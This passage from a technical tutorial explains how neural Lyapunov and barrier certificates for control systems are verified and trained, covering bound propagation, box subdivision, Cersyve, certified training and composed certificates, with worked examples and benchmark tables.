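is largest. Suppose that a box is 2 wide in x₁ and 0.5 wide in x₂, and that the bound is 0.1x₁ + 3x₂ + q. The first rule cuts x₁. The second cuts x₂, whose score is 1.5 against 0.2, because the bound changes far more across the box in that direction. This rule usually saves work, though not always.

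### Looking for a counterexample first

Subdivision cannot prove a false certificate, because a box that contains a counterexample can never pass. α,β-CROWN therefore begins by searching for a counterexample with *projected gradient descent*. It picks many states at random, moves each one a small step toward a violation, and puts it back in the box if it has left.

For forward invariance, a suitable measure of violation is the smaller of −V(x) and V(x⁺), which is positive only at a real counterexample. Under the one-sided controller, a search that starts at x = −0.5 moves left to about −0.91, where the measure is 0.09, and finds a counterexample on the way. A search that starts at x = 0.5 moves right and stops at about 1.11, where the measure has a local maximum of −0.11, so it finds no counterexample. Searching from a batch of starting states makes it less likely that every search gets stuck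 like this.

If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier computes bounds once for the whole box, which is enough to prove an easy property. If the bounds don't prove the property, the verifier subdivides the box and continues to search for counterexamples inside the smaller boxes, where they may be easier to find.

Much of the speed comes from graphics processors (GPUs), which can compute bounds for many boxes at once because each box requires the same operations on different numbers. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously. General-purpose SMT and mixed-integer solvers gain much less from GPUs.

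### Bounding a rate of change

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)). It adds nodes for the gradient to the computation graph, as described earlier, and runs the backward pass through the extended graph. This introduces two new kinds of operation, the derivative of the activation function and multiplication. For tanh, the derivative is a bell-shaped curve, 1 − tanh²(y), which straight lines can enclose. Multiplication appears because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive layers and V̇ multiplies the gradient by the velocity.

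*McCormick bounds* enclose a product between linear functions. If g lies between g₁ and g₂, and v between v₁ and v₂, then (g₂ − g)(v − v₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the first of two upper bounds, and the second comes from (g − g₁)(v₂ − v) in the same way:

gv ≤ v₁g + g₂v − g₂v₁ and gv ≤ v₂g + g₁v − g₁v₂.

Two similar lower bounds follow from (g − g₁)(v − v₁) and (g₂ − g)(v₂ − v).

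In the continuous version of the running example, the two-sided controller gives ẋ = −0.2x, and V(x) = x² − 1. With α = 2, the barrier condition is V̇ + 2V ≤ 0. It holds throughout the box from x = 0.5 to x = 1.1, which extends slightly beyond the certified set, because the left-hand side is at most −0.064 there.

With intervals, the gradient 2x lies between 1 and 2.2 and the velocity between −0.22 and −0.1. Their product is at most −0.1 and 2V is at most 0.42, so the upper bound on the sum is 0.32 and the proof fails. This bound combines the weakest decrease, at x = 0.5, with the highest value of V, at x = 1.1, although no state has both. With the first McCormick bound and the straight line that joins the ends of x², the sum is at most 2.32x − 2.616. The largest value of this expression is −0.064, at x = 1.1, so the condition holds. The second McCormick bound gives 0.08 and the average of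 the two gives 0.008, so both fail. One more cut is enough to make the average work.

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) used the interval version in an early verifier for control barrier functions, described in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. The verifier computed separate ranges for V, its gradient and the velocity, and treated the three as independent. They point out that this makes the method sound but not complete. For a pendulum and a network with 36 tanh units, an average check took 16.2 seconds, slightly longer than the 14.7 seconds an SMT solver needed. However, each check returned more suspicious states for further training. The verifier returned the centre of every tiny box on which it could not prove the condition, whereas the SMT solver returned only a few counterexamples per round and had not produced a proof after 100 rounds.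 Some of those centres may have satisfied the condition, because failing to prove it on a box does not refute it.

### Larger barrier functions

Vertovec and colleagues use linear bounds throughout the calculation. They bound the derivative of each layer by linear functions, combine the layers one at a time with McCormick bounds, and enclose the dynamics by a first-order Taylor expansion plus a bound on its error. This gives a conservative linear bound on the whole barrier condition. Where a control input appears, the method uses whichever of the input's two limits is better for safety.

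They also divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, instead of boxes, and cut each one along its longest edge. They do this because the barrier condition couples several state variables, which makes cuts parallel to the axes less effective. For each simplex, the method checks whether the cautious bound proves the condition. If it doesn't, the method checks whether even the optimistic bound fails somewhere, which would yield a real counterexample. If neither test is conclusive, the method cuts the simplex in two.

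All the networks in their experiments used tanh activations, which gave the largest certified sets, although the code also handles sigmoid, ReLU and leaky ReLU. For the systems without a control input, they gave dReal the same networks.

| System | State variables | Units per hidden layer | Time (s) | Regions | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 (exponential and sine terms) | 2 | 64, 64 | 1.7 | 1,432 | 635 |
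| Barrier 3 (cubic dynamics, two obstacles) | 2 | 64, 64 | 5.8 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| Darboux (polynomial dynamics) | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 145 | 9,142 | Timed out |
| Barrier 4 (aircraft avoiding an obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25 | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 2D-Control (two control inputs) | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 | 4,608 | Not run |
| Cart-pole (one control input) | 4 | 64, 64 | 2,147 | 3,026,098 | Not run |

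The method proved all six certificates and was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two that dReal also proved. It ran on an ordinary graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The Darboux network has 512 hidden units, compared with at most 16 per layer in the Fossil 2.0 benchmarks. These results are strong evidence that network size is no longer the main obstacle for systems with two or three state variables.

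The cart-pole system has only one more state variable than the aircraft, and its network has the same shape, but its proof needed about 119 times as many regions and 85 times as much time. The two systems also differ in their dynamics and controls, so the extra variable may not explain the whole increase. No system in the comparison had more than four state variables.

The cart-pole proof also doesn't show that the pole stays upright, because the state constraint limits only the cart's position. The angle and the two speeds have limits only because the proof needs a bounded region, and the formula doesn't check whether trajectories cross those limits. Unless V is positive there, the proof needs the extra check described earlier on the faces of the box.

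### Checking only the boundary

*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) saves work by checking only the boundary V = 0, as the piece-by-piece methods do. It covers the boundary with small boxes and checks the barrier condition on each.

The method is for ReLU networks, where the derivative of each unit is a step function, 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. It can therefore carry linear bounds in x through the product of the gradient and the dynamics, where earlier methods resorted to intervals. It verified 20 percent more of the boundary than interval methods did, in less total time.

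Hu and colleagues focus on invariance and assume that the certified set already meets the state constraint. They justify this by noting that adding a positive constant to V shrinks the set until it fits. However, the smaller set has a different boundary, so an engineer who shifts V has to do it before the invariance check.

*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to tanh networks with a method called LightCROWN. The exact range of tanh's derivative is easy to compute over an interval of inputs. The derivative is smallest at the end of the interval further from zero, and its largest value is 1 if the interval includes zero. For inputs between −0.5 and 1, the derivative therefore lies between 0.42 and 1. LightCROWN uses these exact ranges in place of general linear approximations.

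The improvement was largest for a planar quadrotor with six state variables and a network of only eight hidden units. With networks trained on worst-case states, LightCROWN verified 92.8 percent of the boundary boxes in 903 seconds, while a version with ordinary CROWN bounds verified 37.5 percent in 1,503 seconds. The shares were 90.5 and 75.6 percent for a steered car with three state variables, and 99.3 and 99.2 percent for a pendulum.

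None of these figures is 100 percent, so these runs proved none of the certificates. When boxes remain, the algorithm returns "unsafe", but "unknown" would be more accurate because the algorithm may have failed to prove a true property.

LightCROWN did not always prove more boxes than the CROWN version. For the car with an ordinarily trained network and α = 0.1, it proved 47.9 percent of the boxes, while the CROWN version proved 50.5 percent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute such reversals to the way the bounds cluster near zero. But LightCROWN could prove fewer of the same boxes only if its final bounds were looser on some of them. An exact range for each derivative still discards how the derivatives vary together, which is the weakness that linear bounds were meant to remove.

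The method for finding the boundary is a more serious concern. Following Hu and colleagues, LightCROWN evaluates V at the corners of each box in a grid and keeps the box only if the signs differ. In the running example, V(x) = |x| − 1 equals 1 at both ends of [−2, 2], so this test would discard a box that contains the whole certified set. A fine grid makes this mistake less likely, and the researchers assume that V is roughly monotonic within each box. But the quadrotor's grid had only six divisions per variable. Bounds on V would identify the boxes that might contain the boundary without assuming monotonicity, and the 2023 ReLU verifier's piece-by-piece method already used them this way.

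### Lyapunov functions for neural controllers

Bound propagation also changed what researchers could prove about stability. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check the discrete-time Lyapunov condition over a box. They compared it with an earlier verifier based on mixed-integer programming, running both on the same trained networks.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN (s) | Mixed-integer tool (s) |
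|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 | 448 |
| Hovering aircraft in a vertical plane | 6 | 217 | 1,935 |

Starting the program took up most of α,β-CROWN's time on the pendulum. Its advantage grew with the number of variables, but neither time in the last row is for a complete proof. Yang, Dai and colleagues discovered that the earlier tool had skipped parts of the aircraft's box, so they checked only the parts it had covered to keep the comparison fair. The earlier tool failed on this system once the omission was corrected.

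Yang, Dai and colleagues then trained and verified networks of their own. The proof took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. They also verified controllers that cannot observe the full state and rely on a second network to estimate it, which adds the estimation errors to the closed loop as extra variables. These proofs took 94 seconds for a pendulum whose controller measures only the angle, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that measures its surroundings with six lidar rays and has eight variables in the combined system. According to the researchers, these were the first formally certified neural Lyapunov controllers of this kind, though they describe the dimensions as still moderate.

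To find a large region of attraction, the program repeats the check with different levels ρ. If the condition holds for one level, it also holds for every lower one, because fewer states then have to satisfy it. The program can therefore find one level that passes and one that fails, and keep testing the midpoint between them. If the gap starts at 0.5, six further checks narrow it to less than 0.01. A check that runs out of time counts as a failure, so the level found may be lower than the highest valid one.

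By 2026 the same verifier covered a much wider range of certificates. The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives formulations for continuous-time stability, barrier functions, contraction and systems with disturbances, and users can state them in a few lines of Python. For a disturbance w, the tutorial allows W to rise by a limited amount at each step:

W(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·W(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ ν.

If this holds wherever W(x) ≤ ρ, every next state stays in the box, and ν ≤ κρ, then the system never leaves the set where W(x) ≤ ρ, because W(x⁺) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. In the running example with x⁺ = 0.8x + w, the function W(x) = |x| satisfies the condition with κ = 0.2 and ψ(w) = |w|. For ρ = 1, the system tolerates any disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.2.

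### Where subdivision becomes impractical

The number of boxes grows steeply with the number of variables. The difficult states lie near the boundary of the certified set, which is a pair of points when there is one variable, a curve when there are two, and a five-dimensional surface when there are six. If the verifier has to divide each range into 16 parts near the boundary, a flat boundary parallel to one side of the box passes through 16 small boxes when there are two variables and about a million when there are six. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the count for two variables and multiplies the count for six by 32. A GPU can process many boxes at once, but each additional variable multiplies the work, so faster hardware makes only a few more variables feasible.

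The way a verifier cuts its boxes can increase the computation needed. LightCROWN halves each box along every variable at once, so each cut in a six-variable system produces 64 boxes, even when cutting along some of those variables barely affects the bound. Cutting along one well-chosen variable at a time produces only two boxes per cut.

Bound propagation can also fail to verify a true Lyapunov condition around the target state. Take W(x) = |x| under the two-sided controller, and require W(x⁺) ≤ 0.9·W(x). This holds everywhere, since W(x⁺) = 0.8|x|. On a box from −ε to ε, however, bound propagation can only show that W(x⁺) is at most 0.8ε and that W(x) is at least 0. The upper bound on W(x⁺) − 0.9·W(x) is therefore 0.8ε, which is positive however small the box is. Cutting the box at exactly zero solves the problem, because both functions are linear on each side. Repeated halving makes that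 cut first on [−2, 2] but never makes it on [−1, 2]. For this reason, Yang, Dai and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target.

For a curved network or a system with several variables, cutting at the target may not be enough. The check can also leave out a small region around the target or allow a tolerance. In one of the tutorial's examples, the program checks that W(x⁺) is less than 0.9·W(x) + 0.000001. If this holds throughout an invariant set, W eventually falls to about 0.00001 or less, but the proof does not show that the system reaches the target.

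In practice, every run has a time limit, 360 seconds by default in the tutorial's software. After an "unknown" result, a longer run may settle the remaining boxes, but it may also keep subdividing boxes around a state where the margin is zero or where the searches have missed a counterexample. The number of remaining boxes is not enough to tell which is happening. Sometimes changing the certificate helps more than extending the run. Training on worst-case states raised the share of the quadrotor's boundary that could be proved with LightCROWN from 71.2 to 92.8 percent, although the share for ordinary CROWN fell from 48.8 to 37.5 percent.

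## Training certificates that can be verified

A counterexample shows where a certificate is wrong, which makes it useful training data. Most methods for building neural certificates therefore alternate between training and verification. Some newer methods also train the network to be easier to verify.

### The learner-verifier loop

A *learner* trains a candidate certificate on a finite sample of states, and a *verifier* checks whether it meets the required conditions at every state. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again. This repeats until the verifier proves that the conditions hold. Computer scientists devised this procedure, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to generate software. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how it came to be used for Lyapunov and barrier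 functions. Fossil and the Lyapunov work by Chang and colleagues both use it.

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) explains that the synthesis procedure is sound even though the learner is not, because a candidate certificate must pass the verifier before anyone relies on it.

However, the loop may never end. Each round corrects the network at only finitely many of the infinitely many states where the conditions must hold. Retraining changes the network everywhere, so it can break a condition at a state that passed before. If the controller has no valid certificate of the required size, or the network is too small to represent one, verification keeps producing counterexamples and nothing shows that the search cannot succeed. Tools therefore set a time limit. For example, the loop in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification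 of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) stops when a candidate passes or the time runs out.

### How certified sets shrink

The one-sided controller, which does nothing when x is negative, produces a loop that never ends. Suppose that the learner can adjust only the left end of the certified set:

V(x) = max(x − 1, −x − b), which certifies the states from −b to 1.

With b = 1, this is V(x) = |x| − 1. The counterexamples lie between −b and −b/1.2. If in each round the verifier returns one near −b/1.2 and the learner moves the left end just past it, b falls by about a sixth each time, from 1 to 0.83, then to 0.69. After 50 rounds b is about 0.0001, and the verifier still finds counterexamples.

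The learner correctly shrinks the set here. With this controller fixed, every negative state eventually leads to a violation, so no valid certificate can include one. A learner that can also change the controller could instead make the controller push negative states back towards zero.

Shrinkage is a defect when it removes safe states as well. Yang and colleagues observed this when they trained value functions on counterexamples with two losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce:

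- For states that break constraint satisfaction, the loss is the average of −V(x). Reducing it raises V and pushes these states out of the certified set.
- For states that break forward invariance, the loss is the average of V(x⁺) − V(x).

Raising V by the same amount everywhere reduces the first loss and leaves the second unchanged, so neither loss prevents V from becoming positive at safe states too. For a robot arm with six state variables, training on these losses alone produced an empty certified set.

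### Cersyve's three stages

Cersyve, the method that Yang and colleagues published in final form in 2025, keeps the controller fixed and trains only the certificate. It has three stages:

1. *Pre-training* fits the network to the discounted value equation with γ = 0.9, using 100,000 batches of 256 random states. The resulting network probably certifies some unsafe states.
2. *Adversarial training* searches for counterexamples from 1,000 states at a time and trains the network on those it finds.
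3. *Verification-guided training* starts when the search has found nothing for a set number of rounds. A mixed-integer solver then checks both safety conditions. If it finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the data and returns to adversarial training.

The middle stage saves time because a pre-trained network usually has many counterexamples and each solver run returns only one. On the robot arm, the search found counterexamples rapidly during the first 10,000 rounds, and the certified set shrank quickly. After that, the solver found most of the few remaining counterexamples, and the size of the set barely changed.

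Yang and colleagues added a technique to each of three steps: the counterexample search, the training on counterexamples, and the pre-training.

### Searching along the boundary

The search looks for a state that breaks forward invariance by trying to increase V(x⁺) while keeping V(x) ≤ 0. It can stop before reaching the maximum, since any such state with V(x⁺) > 0 is a counterexample.

The obvious way to search for counterexamples is to follow the gradient of V(x⁺) and shorten any step that would leave the certified set, but this search gets stuck near the boundary. When the time step is short, x⁺ is close to x, so V(x⁺) and V(x) increase in almost the same direction. The search therefore moves straight toward the boundary, where its steps shrink to almost nothing even if there is a counterexample a little further along the boundary.

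*Boundary-guided backtracking* turns the step as well as shortening it. Let g be the direction in which V(x⁺) increases fastest and n the direction in which V(x) does, both scaled to length 1. The method computes a third direction,

b = (g·n)g − n, also scaled to length 1,

which is perpendicular to g and points back into the certified set. For s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it tries the move

0.8^s · [0.5^s·g + (1 − 0.5^s)·b]

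until one ends inside the set.

Suppose the state is on a vertical boundary with the certified set to its left, so n = (1, 0), and that g = (0.8, 0.6). Shortening a step along g doesn't help, because the shorter step still points out of the set. The new method computes b = (−0.6, 0.8). Its first two attempts, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.08, 0.56), leave the set, but the third, (−0.16, 0.48), stays inside and runs mostly along the boundary. The third step still increases V(x⁺), at least for small steps, because it makes an acute angle with g.

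On a cart-pole, this cut the time spent training on counterexamples from 4,590 seconds to 83. On the robot arm, the new method succeeded after 25,200 rounds, while ordinary backtracking had still not succeeded after 100,000. An older method that returns to the boundary after every step failed on four of the nine tasks, although it was slightly faster on the two simplest.

### Recovering safe states

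*Entering state regularisation* counters shrinkage. It relies on a simple fact: if a state meets the state constraint and its next state is in a valid certified set, adding that state to the set keeps the set valid. In each round, the program samples 1,000 random states and selects those where

c(x) ≤ −δ, V(x) > 0 and V(x⁺) ≤ −δ, with δ = 0.01.

It then adds 0.1 times the average V of these states to the loss, so training lowers V there until the set includes them. The margin δ makes the set less likely to also include nearby unsafe states.

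Under the two-sided controller and V(x) = |x| − 1, every state with |x| between 1 and about 1.24 qualifies. For example, x = 1.2 qualifies because it moves to 0.96. As the set grows, states further out qualify. Under the one-sided controller, no negative state outside the set ever qualifies, because negative states only move further from zero.

Earlier methods instead lowered V at random states, whether safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of safe states in the final certified set on three tasks.

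| Task | No countermeasure | Random states | Entering states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1.4 | 20.7 | 40.4 |
| Point mass avoiding an obstacle | 18.0 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 40.5 | 40.3 |

Selecting entering states made a large difference to the size of the set only on the cart-pole. On every other task, the two countermeasures gave results within six percentage points of each other. Selecting entering states also reduced training on the robot arm from 79,300 rounds to 25,200.

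The selection can be wrong during training, because V is not yet a valid certificate and a selected state may lead into an unsafe part of the set. Yang and colleagues expect this to be rare, since pre-training starts the set close to the correct one and training usually makes it smaller than that.

### Reducing the number of linear pieces

*Activation pattern alignment* makes the mixed-integer proof faster by giving the network fewer linear pieces. Yang and colleagues found that solving time was roughly proportional to the number of pieces.

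During pre-training, the program compares each sampled state with a slightly displaced copy. Let y be the input to a ReLU unit at the original state and ỹ the input at the copy. The unit adds the following penalty:

min(yỹ, 0) / min([yỹ], −ε),

where ε is 0.0001 and the brackets mean that training treats the denominator as a constant. If y and ỹ have the same sign, the penalty is zero. If y = 0.3 and ỹ = −0.1, both numerator and denominator are −0.03, so the penalty is 1. The sum over all units is therefore close to the number of units that switch on or off between the two states. Treating the denominator as a constant lets training reduce the penalty by pushing yỹ towards a positive value.

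The penalty cut the number of pieces by a factor of about five in networks for the dynamics and about four in value networks. Both figures are estimates from the activation patterns at a million sampled states, a sample that misses some pieces. The proof time for a unicycle model fell from 2,598 seconds to 11.6. For a quadrotor with four state variables, training without the penalty ran past the two-hour limit, while with it the final proof took 2.9 seconds.

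Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps all weights small, also reduced proof times. On the cart-pole, proofs took 133 seconds with weight decay and 172 with the alignment penalty. But weight decay increased the number of pieces in the dynamics networks and made them less accurate. The alignment penalty does not apply to units that do not switch, which leaves the network freer to fit the data. A heavier alignment penalty still makes the dynamics network less accurate and the certified set smaller.

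### Results and failures

Yang and colleagues obtained a proved certificate for each of their nine tasks on an ordinary eight-core processor. "Training" in the table covers the work after pre-training, including failed solver runs.

| Task | State variables | Training (s) | Solver runs | Final proof (s) | Safe states certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 | 1 | 0.5 | 94% |
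| Pendulum | 2 | 31 | 1 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 | 1 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 | 4 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55 | 1 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 83 | 1 | 172 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 | 4 | 48 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 | 2 | 312 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 | 15 | 5.5 | 40% |

The last column compares each certified set with the states from which a 100-step simulation showed no violation. Which states those are depends on the controller. The cart-pole's certificate covers 40 percent of the states safe under one linear controller, and a better controller might keep more states safe.

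Together, the three techniques made the method at least about ten times faster on every task except the two simplest. Without them, it ran out of time on the cart-pole, the point mass and the robot dog, and produced an empty set for the robot arm.

The robot dog also shows why verification is needed. Another team had trained a value network for it and used this network, without a proof, as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a state that the network marked as safe by giving it a negative value. In simulation, the trajectory from that state violated the constraint. Their own network gave a positive value along the whole trajectory.

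Success on these tasks does not guarantee success on others. Yang and colleagues list four ways in which the method can fail:

1. Adversarial training keeps finding counterexamples. The search may be too inefficient, or training on new counterexamples may undo what the network learned from old ones.
2. The search finds nothing, but the solver keeps finding counterexamples.
3. The solver exceeds its time limit.
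4. V becomes positive everywhere, which leaves the certified set empty.

Under the one-sided controller, the method could only verify a certificate whose certified set was empty. Any valid nonempty set must contain zero, because the positive states converge to it. If V(0) is negative, the set also includes some negative states, since a network's output is continuous, and the certificate is false. If V(0) is exactly zero, the certificate can be valid, but the solver's non-strict inequality produces a false alarm at zero.

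Yang and colleagues expect all four problems to worsen as the number of state variables grows, and their work covers systems with at most six. The cersyve benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each of the nine tasks.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

A network can satisfy its conditions at every state and still be hard to verify. Suppose that the controller in the running example is u = −k·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), where training chooses k, and that V(x) = |x| − 1. For k between 0.2 and 1.2, the next state is (1.2 − k)x and forward invariance holds. Training on counterexamples therefore has nothing left to correct once k reaches 0.2. But over the whole box [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives

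V(x⁺) ≤ 2(1.2 − k) − 1,

which proves the property only if k is at least 0.7.

*Certified training* reduces the bound itself. In the example, it would keep increasing k until the bound reached zero. Splitting the box at x = 0 also solves the problem, because the bound on each half is then 0.2 − k, which reaches zero at k = 0.2.

Shi and colleagues combine the two remedies in a method called CT-BaB, which trains a controller and a Lyapunov function W together. They measure the violation at a state by

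v(x) = min{ρ − W(x), ReLU(W(x⁺) − (1 − κ)W(x)) + e(x⁺)},

where e(x⁺) is the total amount by which the next state's variables exceed the limits of the box. This number is positive only if x lies below the level ρ and breaks the Lyapunov condition. Bound propagation gives an upper bound v̄ on the violation over a whole box of states. Since every operation in that calculation has a usable gradient, training can adjust the weights to reduce v̄.

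The program starts with a coarse grid of boxes. For each box, the main term of the loss is ReLU(v̄ + 0.0001), which is zero once the bound v̄ proves the condition with a small margin. A second term with a much smaller weight penalises the worst violation a gradient search finds in the box. After each pass through the data, the program halves every unproved box along the variable that gives the lowest total loss for the two halves. For a planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

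By the end of training, the bounds proved at least 94 percent of the boxes for every system. α,β-CROWN then started from the training boxes and subdivided the unproved ones until it had proved them all. Reusing the boxes made verification much faster for a quadrotor that has to estimate its state from lidar readings. α,β-CROWN took 0.8 hours starting from the training boxes, but had not finished after 12 hours starting from a single box.

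Shi and colleagues compared their networks with those that Yang, Dai and colleagues had trained on counterexamples.

| System | State variables | Earlier proof time | New proof time | Growth of certified region | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times | 1% |
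| Quadrotor with lidar | 8, including estimation errors | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

The quadrotor regions are far larger than before, but the last column, calculated from the reported volumes, shows that they still fill very little of their boxes. There may, however, be no controller that can stabilise a whole box.

The proof times also exclude training, which rose from eight minutes to 1.5 hours for the planar quadrotor. This raised the total slightly, from 1.2 hours to 1.5. For the quadrotor with lidar, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. Certified training therefore saves time when the proof takes longer than training, and even when it doesn't save time, it can yield a larger region.

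For every system with more than two physical state variables, W was quadratic, and only the controller and state estimator were neural networks. These results are therefore good evidence about verifying neural controllers, but they provide little evidence about large neural certificates.

A later tutorial by Li and colleagues presents certified training for any condition that α,β-CROWN can bound, not only Lyapunov conditions. For continuous-time systems, a later two-stage method by Li and colleagues estimates the boundary of the region of attraction, uses the estimate to choose training states, and updates the training box during training. It produced the large cart-pole region mentioned earlier.

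### Several certificates instead of one

Dividing the task can also make a proof easier. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) train a sequence of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller takes the system from nearby states to the goal. Each later one starts from a larger region and only has to reach the set that the previous certificate covers. At run time, a simple program switches controllers each time the system reaches the next set.

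In the running example, let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.1. With the two-sided controller, one certificate can cover the states up to |x| = 0.5, and another can cover the move from |x| = 1 to |x| = 0.5. The outer certificate then needs to decrease only where |x| is above 0.5. The controller lowers |x| by at least 0.1 per step there, whereas a single certificate for the whole range could guarantee a decrease of only 0.02 per step near the goal.

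Each certificate V is a discrete-time version of the "reach while avoid" certificate described earlier. V must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and each step from a certified state outside the goal must lower V by at least a fixed amount ε.

Mandal and colleagues also *filter* each certificate by setting V to a fixed low value in the goal region and a fixed high value in the unsafe region. The network then has to learn V only outside these regions. The condition on unsafe states holds automatically, and a step into the goal counts as progress whatever the network outputs.

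### The docking experiment

In the experiment, a 12-kilogram spacecraft must dock with another. The model has two position and two velocity variables, and the thrusters can push with up to one newton along each axis. The spacecraft starts at rest and must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the target. The permitted speed falls as it gets closer.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, produced controllers that docked easily, but their safety was unpredictable. Two controllers each docked in all 4,000 of their simulated runs. The one with two layers of 64 units never broke the safety rule, but the one with two layers of 32 units obeyed it in only 5 percent of runs.

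For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two layers of 20 ReLU units and a certificate with two layers of 30. They trained both in a learner-verifier loop with Marabou, a sound and complete neural network verifier. After each counterexample, they added several nearby states to the data so that training would correct the whole neighbourhood. They ran each setting five times with a limit of 12 hours, and the table shows how many runs produced a proof.

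| Largest starting offset along each axis | One certificate | One filtered certificate | Sequence of filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not needed |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not needed |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5, with two stages |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, with two or three stages |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, with two to four stages |
| 11 m | Not run | Not run | 5 of 5, with five stages |

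For 11 metres, the average time was 7.7 hours and the fastest run took 5.7 hours. These totals include only the fastest run of each earlier stage. Three of the five runs failed in the first stage, which covered offsets of up to 3 metres, so producing the result took considerably more computation than the totals include.

Adding stages did not always save time. For 5 metres, sequences of two, three and four certificates took 3.0, 2.7 and 3.8 hours on average. Mandal and colleagues chose the intermediate regions by hand and left a general rule for choosing them to future work.

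The experiment is strong evidence that composition extends what a verifier can handle, since single certificates failed beyond 3 metres. However, the original docking task starts up to 150 metres away. The guarantee of arrival is also loose, because V must decrease by only 0.0000001 per step. If V can fall by 11 in total, the proof allows up to 110 million steps, whereas most controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps in the simulations before certificate training.

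### What each method gives up

| Method | Controller | Proof time | Certified set | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | Fixed | 0.5 s to 5 minutes | 40 to 96% of the safe states | Some safe states, and accuracy in the dynamics network |
| Certified training | Trained with the certificate | 2 s to 0.8 h | Up to 164 times larger than before | Up to two hours of training |
| Composition | One for each stage, trained with its certificate | 5.7 to 9.1 h for 11 m, including training | Grows with each stage | More networks, and regions chosen by hand |

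The times come from different systems and computers, so the table does not rank the methods.

Cersyve leaves the controller's performance unchanged, but it cannot certify a state that this controller would not keep safe. Certified training and composition can change the controller to make a proof possible, as in the example where k rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Both methods penalize violations during training, and certified training also rewards a large region, but neither objective includes a term for fuel use or comfort. The controller that is easiest to certify may therefore perform worse than the original.

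A safety filter avoids this conflict because it uses the certified controller only as a backup. Performance then depends more on the size of the certified set. On the cart-pole, Cersyve's certified set leaves out 60 percent of the safe states, and a filter built on its certificate would block any action that led to one of them.

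## Differences between the verified model and the real system

Yang and colleagues' cart-pole certificate applies to a neural network that predicts how the cart moves. On a real cart, the prediction is slightly wrong, the sensors have errors, and the controller acts only at intervals. A proof can allow for these differences if engineers can quantify each one.

### What a proof covers

A proof of the two safety conditions applies only to the dynamics, box, constraint and controller model stated in the query. In the running example, these are x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the box [−2, 2], the constraint |x| ≤ 1.5 and a controller that outputs exactly −0.4x. The proof does not rule out an overheating motor, because the constraint does not include temperature. It also does not cover a controller whose first command arrives one step late, which lets the system move from 1 to 1.2 and out of the certified set.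 The proof also assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that rounding errors are harmless.

Suppose a disturbance w is added at each step, so that x⁺ = 0.8x + w under the two-sided controller. If |w| ≤ 0.2, a state in the certified set of V(x) = |x| − 1 stays there, because |x⁺| is at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. This is the same bound as for the Lyapunov function |x| earlier. A larger disturbance can push the state out of the set. For example, w = 0.21 takes it from 1 to 1.01.

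The state can leave the certified set without violating the constraint. A constant disturbance w drives the state towards 5w. If w = 0.25, the state approaches 1.25, which still meets the constraint, but if w = 0.31, it approaches 1.55, which does not. The wider certificate |x| − 1.5 tolerates disturbances of up to 0.3, but a larger certified set does not always tolerate larger disturbances. For example, a car at the highest speed from which it can still stop before a wall has no margin for disturbance, so a certified set that includes this state tolerates none.

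The disturbance can enter the query as an extra input:

V(x) > 0 or V(0.8x + w) ≤ 0, for every x in [−2, 2] and every w in [−0.2, 0.2].

Alternatively, the verifier can check for a margin, V(0.8x) ≤ −0.2 wherever V(x) ≤ 0. This covers errors of up to 0.2 in the next state, because V(x) = |x| − 1 never changes by more than x does. The margin adds no variable to the search, but it can be too cautious because it allows for every error raising V as steeply as possible.

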